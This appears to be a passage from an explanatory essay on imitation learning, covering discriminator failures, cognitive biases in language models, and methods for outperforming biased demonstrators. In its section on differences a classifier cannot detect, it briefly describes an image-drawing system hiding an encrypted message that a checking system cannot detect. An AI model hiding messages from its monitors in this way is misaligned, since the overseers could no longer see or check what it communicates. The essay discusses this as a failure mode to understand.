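For some purposes, copying behaviour is enough. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues warn that IRL may not scale safely because it wrongly assumes that people act to maximise a reward. They consider it plausible that a powerful system could safely aim to do what a trusted person would do after thinking it over. In Arbital's *Against mimicry*, Christiano says the main attraction of a "copycat" is that it "never does anything you wouldn't do". In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially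 Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) reject six arguments that an advanced imitator of humans could cause human extinction.

On this view, inherited biases are tolerable because people already live with each other's mistakes. But the approach works only if the imitator can copy human behaviour, and Christiano himself thought the idea "seriously flawed" because the imitator often can't.

### Classifiers that learn the wrong difference

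A classifier can use any difference between demonstrator and imitator, even one unrelated to the task. Suppose all the woman's recorded walks took place in sunshine. The classifier can then detect the imitator whenever it rains, whatever route the imitator takes.

*Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Żołna, Reed and colleagues, 2019) shows that this problem gets worse as the imitator improves. Early in training, the classifier can recognise the robot by its clumsy movements. Once the robot moves as a person would, only irrelevant differences remain, so the classifier relies on them increasingly. Its output then stops being useful for training, and the robot's performance falls.

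Żołna and colleagues trained simulated robot arms from camera images, with 100 human demonstrations per task. An ordinary GAIL agent could learn to lift a block, but it failed when two other blocks were on the table. To fix this, they used the opening frames of each recording, before the human or the robot had begun the task. If the classifier can tell the human's opening frames from the robot's, it must be relying on something irrelevant, so training penalises it for telling them apart. They also cut the robot's attempts short once it began to succeed, so that successful behaviour stayed rare in its data and the classifier could still treat it as a sign of the demonstrator. With both changes, the robot reached the human demonstrators' level on four tasks, including stacking and insertion. With only the shorter attempts, it did worse on all four and failed completely at insertion.

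The remedy works because a designer has decided that nothing in the opening frames matters. Żołna and colleagues argue that general-purpose methods for preventing overfitting can't replace this decision, since an irrelevant difference may be more consistent than a relevant one. The problem resembles that of choosing a noise model, because the data show how two sets of behaviour differ but not which differences are important.

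### Feats the imitator cannot copy

Imitation can also go wrong when the demonstrator can do something the imitator can't. Christiano imagines a person who stacks blocks in three seconds and succeeds 95% of the time, while the pile collapses in the other 5% of attempts. The robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock them over just as the person does.

The person never stacks slowly, so a slow success must be the robot's. The robot's best policy, by the usual measures of imitation, is therefore to fail every time. The Jensen–Shannon divergence that GAIL minimises is 1.19 if the robot always fails and 1.39, the highest possible value, if it always succeeds slowly. If the robot sometimes fails and sometimes succeeds slowly, the divergence is between these values.

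This means an imitator can be more biased than its demonstrator when the demonstrator's lapses are easier to copy than the sensible behaviour. If a delivery robot couldn't manage the steps on the woman's route to the café but could follow her route to the donut shop, the best imitation would go to the donut shop every day, even if the robot knew of a ramp to the café that she never used.

In Christiano's video game example, a person sometimes collects a star, which the AI player can't learn to do. The classifier may then learn to label anyone who collects a star as human. The AI player spends its time trying to collect stars and scores few points, although it could have matched the person's score without them. Christiano proposes that the person find out what the classifier has learned, stop collecting stars and play well in some other way. The classifier then trains on the new demonstrations,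 and the process repeats.

He develops this into a game for three players in Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway*. The human always completes the task but tries to look like the AI, the AI tries to look like the human, and a second AI guesses which is which. In the block example, the human would learn to stack slowly, and the robot could then copy a successful demonstration. The procedure can teach any task that both can do in ways the second AI can't distinguish, which may be less than either can do alone. For example, they share no way to move if one can only walk and the other can only crawl.

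The human also has to understand what distinguishes the AI's behaviour from her own, perhaps through trial and error or an explanation from the second AI. The second AI must itself be able to tell success from failure. Christiano reports no experiments and says that putting the proposal into practice poses many challenges. The proposal would also do little about bias. It lets the demonstrator change how she does a task but relies on her to complete it every time, and someone who ends up at the donut shop instead of the café on two days out of three can't do that.

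### Differences the classifier cannot detect

Training penalises an imitator only for the differences from human behaviour that the classifier detects. Taylor and colleagues give the example of a question-answering system whose classifier can detect errors in grammar but not in content. Training will then produce grammatical answers that may be wrong.

A more capable classifier doesn't always solve this. In another of their examples, one system draws pictures of cats and a second checks them for hidden messages. The first could encrypt a message and store it in the finest details of the image, where a normal picture would have random noise. Without the key, the second system couldn't tell the message from noise, even if it were more intelligent than the first.

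Arbital's *Safe training procedures for human-imitators* compares this weakness with that of methods that score an imitator by the probability it gives to a person's real answers, as behavioural cloning does. Hidden messages aren't a problem for those methods, because adding one doesn't make the person's answers more probable. But the score doesn't show how good the imitation is in absolute terms. If people always solve their Sudoku puzzles and the imitator can't, a classifier can expose the imitator by checking its solutions, whereas a low probability score might only mean that people's answers are hard to predict.

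### Biases in language models

Language models are the largest use of behavioural cloning. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the text so far is the state and the next word is the action. Developers then fine-tune the models on examples of good answers and often on human ratings. If imitation copies mistakes, these models should have human biases, and many experiments have found that they do.

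In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2025) built 30,000 tests for 30 biases and ran them on 20 models. Each test compares a neutral question with one designed to trigger a bias. In an anchoring test, for example, the neutral version asks what share of a budget to allocate, and the second version first asks whether the share should be more than 74%. A model gets a positive score if it chooses a larger share in the second version.

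Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, used these tests and two others to find out which stage of training the biases come from. They fine-tuned two models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on their own instruction datasets and on each other's, with three runs for each combination. The models' biases grouped more closely by pretraining than by fine-tuning data, whereas the reverse would be expected if the fine-tuning data caused them. On a scale where 1 means perfectly separate groups and 0 means no separation, grouping by pretraining scored 0.104 and grouping by fine-tuning data scored 0.028. They found the same pattern in versions of Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B that other developers had fine-tuned.

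These results fit the idea that models absorb biases from human text, but they don't prove it. OLMo and T5 differ in design as well as in their pretraining text, and a score of 0.104 indicates loose groups. Some biases also ran in the opposite direction to the human ones. In a test of whether believable conclusions sway judgements of valid arguments, fine-tuning raised T5's score from −0.03 to 0.50 but lowered OLMo's from 0.04 to −0.32. All four models are far smaller than today's best.

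Language models can copy human biases, but they imitate people imperfectly and can also exaggerate those biases or show ones that people lack. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, examined omission bias, the tendency to prefer doing nothing in a moral dilemma. According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, the models showed this bias more strongly than people did. Their advice also depended on whether the question's wording made an option a "yes" or a "no", but people's answers did not.

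Training on human feedback removes some biases but can leave others. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji, 2026) reviews evidence that this training reduces the prejudice models express when asked directly about a social group, but not the prejudice in their decisions. In one experiment it cites, several models described African Americans positively when asked, yet were more likely to recommend convicting a speaker of African American English than a speaker of Standard American English who said the same thing. Raters can penalise an openly prejudiced answer, but they may not notice a biased decision, or may share the bias behind it. The paper is a commentary arguing for regulation, so its selection of studies may lean towards the alarming ones.

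A model can have a bias score similar to people's without making mistakes the way people do. In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave 54 open-weight models text versions of 13 psychological tasks and compared the results with human data. One was a memory task that asks whether an item matches the one a fixed number of steps earlier. Like people, the models were more easily misled by items that matched the wrong step than by other non-matching items. But they also reported false matches on those other items far more often than people did, and larger models were not consistently closer to people. *CogBias* (2026) reports that biases in language models are systematic and partly correctable, but attributes them to statistical patterns in text rather than the mental shortcuts that produce them in humans. A noise model built for people may therefore be wrong for a language model that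 learned from them.

Developers who want to remove these biases have to decide what counts as one. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026), in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, use the example of two treatments, one described as having a 10% death rate and the other a 90% survival rate. Most people choose the second, although the figures are equivalent. That is plainly an error in a logic test, but a doctor may describe a treatment in terms of survival because it compares well with the alternatives, and a patient who responds to the wording may be picking up useful information. Dentella and colleagues argue that whether such a habit works well depends on the situation and on which outcomes people value, so a developer who trains it out of a model is making a normative choice.

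## Outperforming a biased demonstrator by imitation

A perfect copy of a person performs only as well as she does, but researchers have built imitators that outperform the people they learned from. Such an imitator must follow the demonstrations in some places and depart from them in others, and each method has its own rule for deciding where. This rule serves as a noise model, and it corrects only the kinds of mistake it describes.

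### Knowing which features are good

Abbeel and Ng's apprenticeship learning matches the demonstrator's average features, so the imitator earns about as much reward as the demonstrator but not much more. *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (Syed and Schapire, 2007) removed this upper limit by assuming that the designer knows whether each feature is good or bad.

They define every feature so that more of it is better, for example by counting the absence of collisions. The unknown weights w are then never negative, and they add up to 1. The imitator plays a game against an imaginary opponent, who picks the weights that make the imitator look worst in comparison with the demonstrator:

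v* = max over policies, min over weights, of w · μ(imitator) − w · μ(demonstrator)

As before, μ is a policy's feature expectations. The value v* can't be negative, because the imitator can always match the demonstrator and score zero. If v* is positive, some policy beats the demonstrator whatever the true weights are.

To find it, the algorithm starts with equal weights and computes the best policy for them. It then shifts weight towards the features on which that policy does worst relative to the demonstrator, and repeats. It ends with a collection of policies and picks one at random for each attempt.

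Syed and Schapire tested the method in a driving simulator with three features: speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road.

| Demonstrator | How the demonstrator drives | Abbeel and Ng's method | Syed and Schapire's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast driver | Fast, 1.1 collisions per second | The same | Fast, 0.5 collisions per second |
| Bad driver | Slow, 2.23 collisions and 8 off-road events per second | The same | Medium speed, no collisions, always on the road |
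| None | – | – | Medium speed, no collisions, always on the road |

With the bad driver, the method drove the same way as it did with no demonstrator, so the improvement came from what the designers knew about the features. A designer who doesn't know whether a feature is good can include both the feature and its negative. Syed and Schapire show that if a designer does this for every feature, v* falls to zero and the method goes back to copying the demonstrator.

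Even with the right features, the method corrects only some mistakes. The opponent may put all the weight on a single feature, so the best policy has to do at least as well as the demonstrator on every feature. A policy that imitates the fast driver therefore can't slow down to avoid the remaining collisions, even if the driver's speed was a mistake.

Temptation is a mistake of this kind, because it trades one good thing for another. Suppose the features are the pleasure of smoking and later health. A day without cigarettes improves health but loses pleasure, so if a man smokes on 95% of days, his imitator will too, whether the man is contented or tempted. If the designer removed pleasure from the features, the imitator would never smoke, whichever man it copied.

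### Copying the most common choice

Another way to improve on people is to combine them. Suppose three people each choose the better of two options 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 78.4%

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Transcendence* that an imitator can get this benefit without holding a vote. When it learns from many people, it learns the average of their policies. If it samples its actions from that average, it earns the average of their rewards, and Zhang and colleagues prove that it never beats the best of them. But if it always takes the most probable action, it in effect follows the majority.

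Developers of language models control this with a setting called temperature, τ. The usual formula replaces each action's probability p with one proportional to p^(1/τ). At τ = 1 the probabilities stay the same, and when τ is near zero the model almost always takes its most probable action.

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea by training networks to predict the next move in online chess games. They trained each network only on games between players below a certain rating. At a temperature of 0.001, the networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500. At ordinary temperatures, they did not outperform the players they were trained on. For the network with the 1000 limit, the lower temperature raised the share of moves that matched a chess engine's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. Most of the benefit came from a small number of positions where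 weak players blunder in different ways, so the good move is still the most common.

The network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a 1500 player who makes random errors, but that a 1500 player does not resemble a 2000 player who makes random errors. As evidence, they report that the stronger players' moves in common positions were less varied, so these players presumably tend to make the same mistakes.

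A low-temperature imitator can also outperform a single demonstrator. Zhang and colleagues prove that it does when the demonstrator usually acts perfectly and otherwise acts at random. If the woman gave in to the smell of donuts at one lunch in three, a low-temperature imitator would go to the café every day. But she gives in at two lunches out of three, so the imitator goes to the donut shop 80% of the time at a temperature of 0.5, and every time at a temperature near zero. Lowering the temperature raises its regret from 1.4 per lunch, the same as hers, to 2.1.

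### Mistakes that people share

Adding people doesn't help if most of them tend to pick the worse option. The table shows how often a majority picks the better option when people choose independently.

| Each person picks the better option | Majority of 3 | Majority of 101 |
|---|---|---|
| 70% of the time | 78% | Over 99.9% |
| 40% of the time | 35% | 2% |

In the lower row, each person takes the biased option with probability 0.6, and the majority vote of 101 people takes it about 98% of the time. This is Condorcet's eighteenth-century jury theorem. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) gives a modern version in which the chance of a wrong majority shrinks exponentially with the number of voters if each is right more than half the time. The chance of a correct majority shrinks the same way if each is right less than half the time.

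Real groups are usually right about some things and wrong about others. Suppose people answer correctly 80% of the time on nine questions out of ten, but only 40% of the time on the tenth, which contains a misleading cue. One person is then right 76% of the time overall. The majority vote of a very large group is right 90% of the time, and adding more voters will not raise that further. Aksu proves that a shared cause of error sets such a limit exactly when it can push the group below chance.

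Recent tests show how often language models can make the same errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. The majority answer was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Yet for 98.4% of the questions, at least one model chose the right answer. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

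Asking one model repeatedly helps even less. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) had models cast votes on behalf of people. Claude gave the same vote in all five runs for more than 99% of voters, and five runs represented the worst-served group no better than one run did. Repeated sampling from one imitator therefore can't be counted on to produce independent answers. Because these errors come from models, they don't measure how much human demonstrators' mistakes overlap.

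Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, accept that people who know little about a topic often share the same misconceptions. They first confirmed that averaging works when errors are scattered, using simulated experts who each knew only 20% of the facts in an invented world and replaced the rest with random errors. A model trained on 100 such experts answered more than 80% of questions correctly, because the true answer was more common than any particular false one.

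They then studied a different way to benefit from a group, in which people write more about some subjects than others. Suppose a lawyer answers legal questions correctly 90% of the time and questions about cryptography 50% of the time, and a cryptographer does the reverse. Over an equal mix of questions, each is right 70% of the time. If each writes nine tenths of the answers in their own field, a model that copies the mixture is right 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 86% of the time, even without a low temperature. If each instead writes nine tenths of the answers in the other's field, the model is right 54% of the time. The method therefore assumes that people write more about the subjects they know better.

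A third possibility is that an imitator combines facts from different experts. If one expert knows which town a person was born in and another knows which country that town is in, the imitator could work out the person's country of birth even if none of its demonstrators knew it. Combining facts might also correct some false beliefs, but it wouldn't identify a tempting choice as a mistake, because that also requires a standard for judging choices.

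### Ranking and weighting demonstrations

An imitator can learn more from the better demonstrations if someone can identify them. In 2019 Daniel Brown and colleagues introduced T-REX, which learns a reward function from ranked demonstrations and aims to outperform the best of them. Their later method, D-REX, ranks demonstrations automatically. *When a Robot Is More Capable Than a Human* (Li, Jain and colleagues, 2025) also describes a 2021 method that adds random noise to a demonstrator's behaviour and treats the noisier versions as worse.

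That assumption is reasonable for a skilled driver, whom noise can only hurt, but it fails for someone with a strong bias. The woman who eats donuts at two lunches out of three averages 5.7. If noise made her choice completely random, she would eat them at only half her lunches and average 6.05. A system that ranked her usual behaviour above the noisy version would conclude that donuts are better.

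Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Imitating the Imperfect*, try to handle systematic errors without any quality labels for training. They assume that every demonstrator i mixes the same two policies, one optimal and one not, in different proportions:

demonstrator i's behaviour = αᵢ × optimal behaviour + (1 − αᵢ) × suboptimal behaviour

The system is given neither the two policies nor the proportions αᵢ. It trains a classifier to predict which demonstrator produced each action. If one person uses the optimal policy 90% of the time and another uses it 10% of the time, actions that come mostly from the first person are probably optimal. The system alternates between scoring the actions and re-estimating the proportions, then trains an imitator to choose high-scoring actions.

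The data don't show which of the two policies is optimal, because swapping them and replacing every αᵢ with 1 − αᵢ fits equally well. This is a simple case of the ambiguity raised by the twin with the opposite wants. Pan and colleagues resolve it by asking an expert about five actions, and they found that one answer worked about as well. One answer is enough to identify the optimal policy only because the model has already reduced all behaviour to two policies.

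The tests of the method used simulated bodies that learn to run or swim, with six simulated demonstrators. In one test the demonstrators used the optimal policy between 10% and 90% of the time, and in the other between 5% and 15%. The table compares the imitator's scores with the average score expected of the best demonstrator in each test, calculated from the published scores of the two policies.

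| Task | Best demonstrator, 90% optimal | Imitator | Best demonstrator, 15% optimal | Imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 6,216 | 6,085 | 2,091 | 5,932 |
| HalfCheetah | 14,756 | 8,751 | 5,818 | 7,335 |
| Swimmer | 310 | 305 | 86 | 195 |
| Walker2d | 5,130 | 3,959 | 1,317 | 2,962 |

The imitator easily beat the best demonstrator when all the demonstrators were poor, but not when one was good. It did much better than earlier imitation methods in both tests. However, the researchers set roughly what share of the data the system treated as optimal, and they used the true value. On the Ant task with poor demonstrators, doubling the share from 10% to 20% cut the score from 5,932 to 1,757. Halving it made hardly any difference, so a low guess would be safer than a high one.

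The method relies mainly on the assumption of two shared policies. This assumption allows the suboptimal policy to be systematically wrong, which many earlier methods don't. But if everyone gave in to the smell of donuts equally often, the proportions would all be the same and the classifier would have nothing to learn from. And if some people preferred the café while others preferred donuts, the method would treat their difference in taste as a difference in skill. It would label one group as experts, and a single person's answer would determine which group.

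### Signals from outside the demonstrations

Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning*, write that an imitator cannot improve on its expert without a true reward or some other correcting signal. This is too strong for random errors, which averaging can remove, but it describes systematic bias well. In their method, the agent follows the expert while the expert seems to know better, and otherwise learns from the environment's reward. This suits a game with a score, but no such score exists when the problem is that nobody knows what the demonstrator wants.

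Some correcting signals come from the demonstrators themselves. People who guide a robot arm often fumble a grasp and try again. In *Beyond Monotonic Progress*, Qin, Lu and colleagues (2026) have annotators mark when each correction begins. The researchers train a model to predict how well the task is going, with a dip just before each correction and a rise after it. The robot clones the demonstrations but gives little weight to actions that lead into a dip.

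Across four tasks on a real robot arm, including folding a towel and stacking blocks, with 20 trials per task, plain cloning succeeded in 41% of trials. Cloning weighted by an ordinary measure of progress succeeded in 63%, and the new method in 80%. On a separate set of annotated recordings, the new method gave bad actions an average weight of 0.11, compared with 1 in plain cloning. The trials compared only imitation methods, so they don't show that the robot did better than the people who guided it.

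The method assumes that a retry marks a mistake and that what follows is an improvement. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that some retries are exploratory and some corrections fail. More fundamentally, people correct only the mistakes they notice and want to undo. The woman in the donut shop, for example, doesn't walk out and start again. A smoker who quits for a week and then relapses has reversed his choice twice, so the method would label first the smoking and then the quitting a mistake.

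Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Critique Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, attach a short written critique to each action. The critique covers how far the task has progressed, whether the action is good and how to move instead. A small language model learns to predict these critiques. The imitator then learns to copy a set of expert demonstrations while choosing actions that would receive the same critiques as the expert's actions.

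In simulation, this succeeded at closing a box 80.4% of the time, compared with 54.8% for cloning the expert data alone, and at pushing two blocks into place 47.2% of the time, compared with 34.4%. A rival method without critiques reached 82.0% on the box but only 3.6% on the blocks. The method is trained to match the expert, so it can make good use of poor demonstrations but cannot detect an expert's bias.

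The critiques come from rules that the researchers wrote for each task. When they used critiques from o4-mini instead, a language model well behind today's best, success at closing the box fell to 55.2%. That is about the same as with the correct critiques in random order. A larger captioning model raised it to 61.6%. So the benefit depended heavily on the content of the rules, which already specified what a good action was.

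A robot can also outdo its teacher because it is freer to move. Someone who controls an arm with a joystick may have to switch modes to change direction, so the demonstration is slow and jerky. Li and colleagues ignore the person's actions and learn only how close each state is to the goal. A state n steps before the end of a demonstration gets a value of δⁿ, where δ is between 0 and 1, and the robot earns a reward whenever this value rises. When the robot passes through unfamiliar states between two familiar ones, the system interpolates their values, so the robot can find shortcuts that the joystick didn't allow.

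On a real robot arm, the time to pick up and place an object fell from 100 seconds with ordinary imitation to 12 seconds with Li and colleagues' method. They assume that the demonstrator reaches the right goal and acts as well as the controls permit, which is probably true when the problem is an awkward joystick. If the method were applied to the woman's lunches, it would treat the donut shop as the right goal and find a faster way there.

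### Copying people who have AI assistants

Christiano proposes a more ambitious route in the Arbital essay on apprenticeship learning. He argues that the demonstrators can use AI systems themselves, so a system that copies them could "radically exceed human capabilities", although many researchers thought that imitation could never go far beyond human ability. He says it is a big open question how much of the available AI ability this approach can use.

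One way to apply the idea is in rounds. In each round, a person works with several copies of the current imitator, and a new imitator learns from the combined result. Suppose the new imitator copies the majority answer of three assistants whose mistakes are independent.

| Chance of the better choice at the start | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 78% | 88% | 96% |
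| 40% | 35% | 28% | 20% |

Random mistakes disappear while a shared bias grows. If the assistants all make the same mistakes, as the repeated runs of Claude nearly did, neither row changes.

Assistants can do more than vote, and checking each other's work is more promising. Aksu shows that a check multiplies the odds of a correct answer by

Λ = P(accept | correct) / P(accept | wrong)

provided that the checker's errors are independent of the original ones. If a person is right 70% of the time and the checker accepts 90% of correct answers but only 30% of wrong ones, Λ is 3. The odds rise from 7:3 to 21:3, so 87.5% of the accepted answers are correct. A checker that shares the person's bias may find wrong answers just as convincing as right ones. Then Λ is 1 and the check achieves nothing. If it accepts 60% of correct answers and 90% of wrong ones, only 61% of the accepted answers are correct.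 Aksu notes that reversing the verdicts of such a checker would make it useful, but someone would first have to know that it favours wrong answers.

Whether a bias persists through the rounds therefore depends on what the assistants add. The misinformed smoker would benefit from an assistant that looked up the medical evidence, and an imitator trained on his assisted choices would learn the corrected choices. For the tempted smoker, an assistant that copied his daily choices would recommend smoking, while one that copied the choices he makes a year ahead would recommend it slightly less than half the time. Someone has to decide which choices the assistant should learn from, and that decision is the same kind of normative assumption that would have been needed to infer what he wants.
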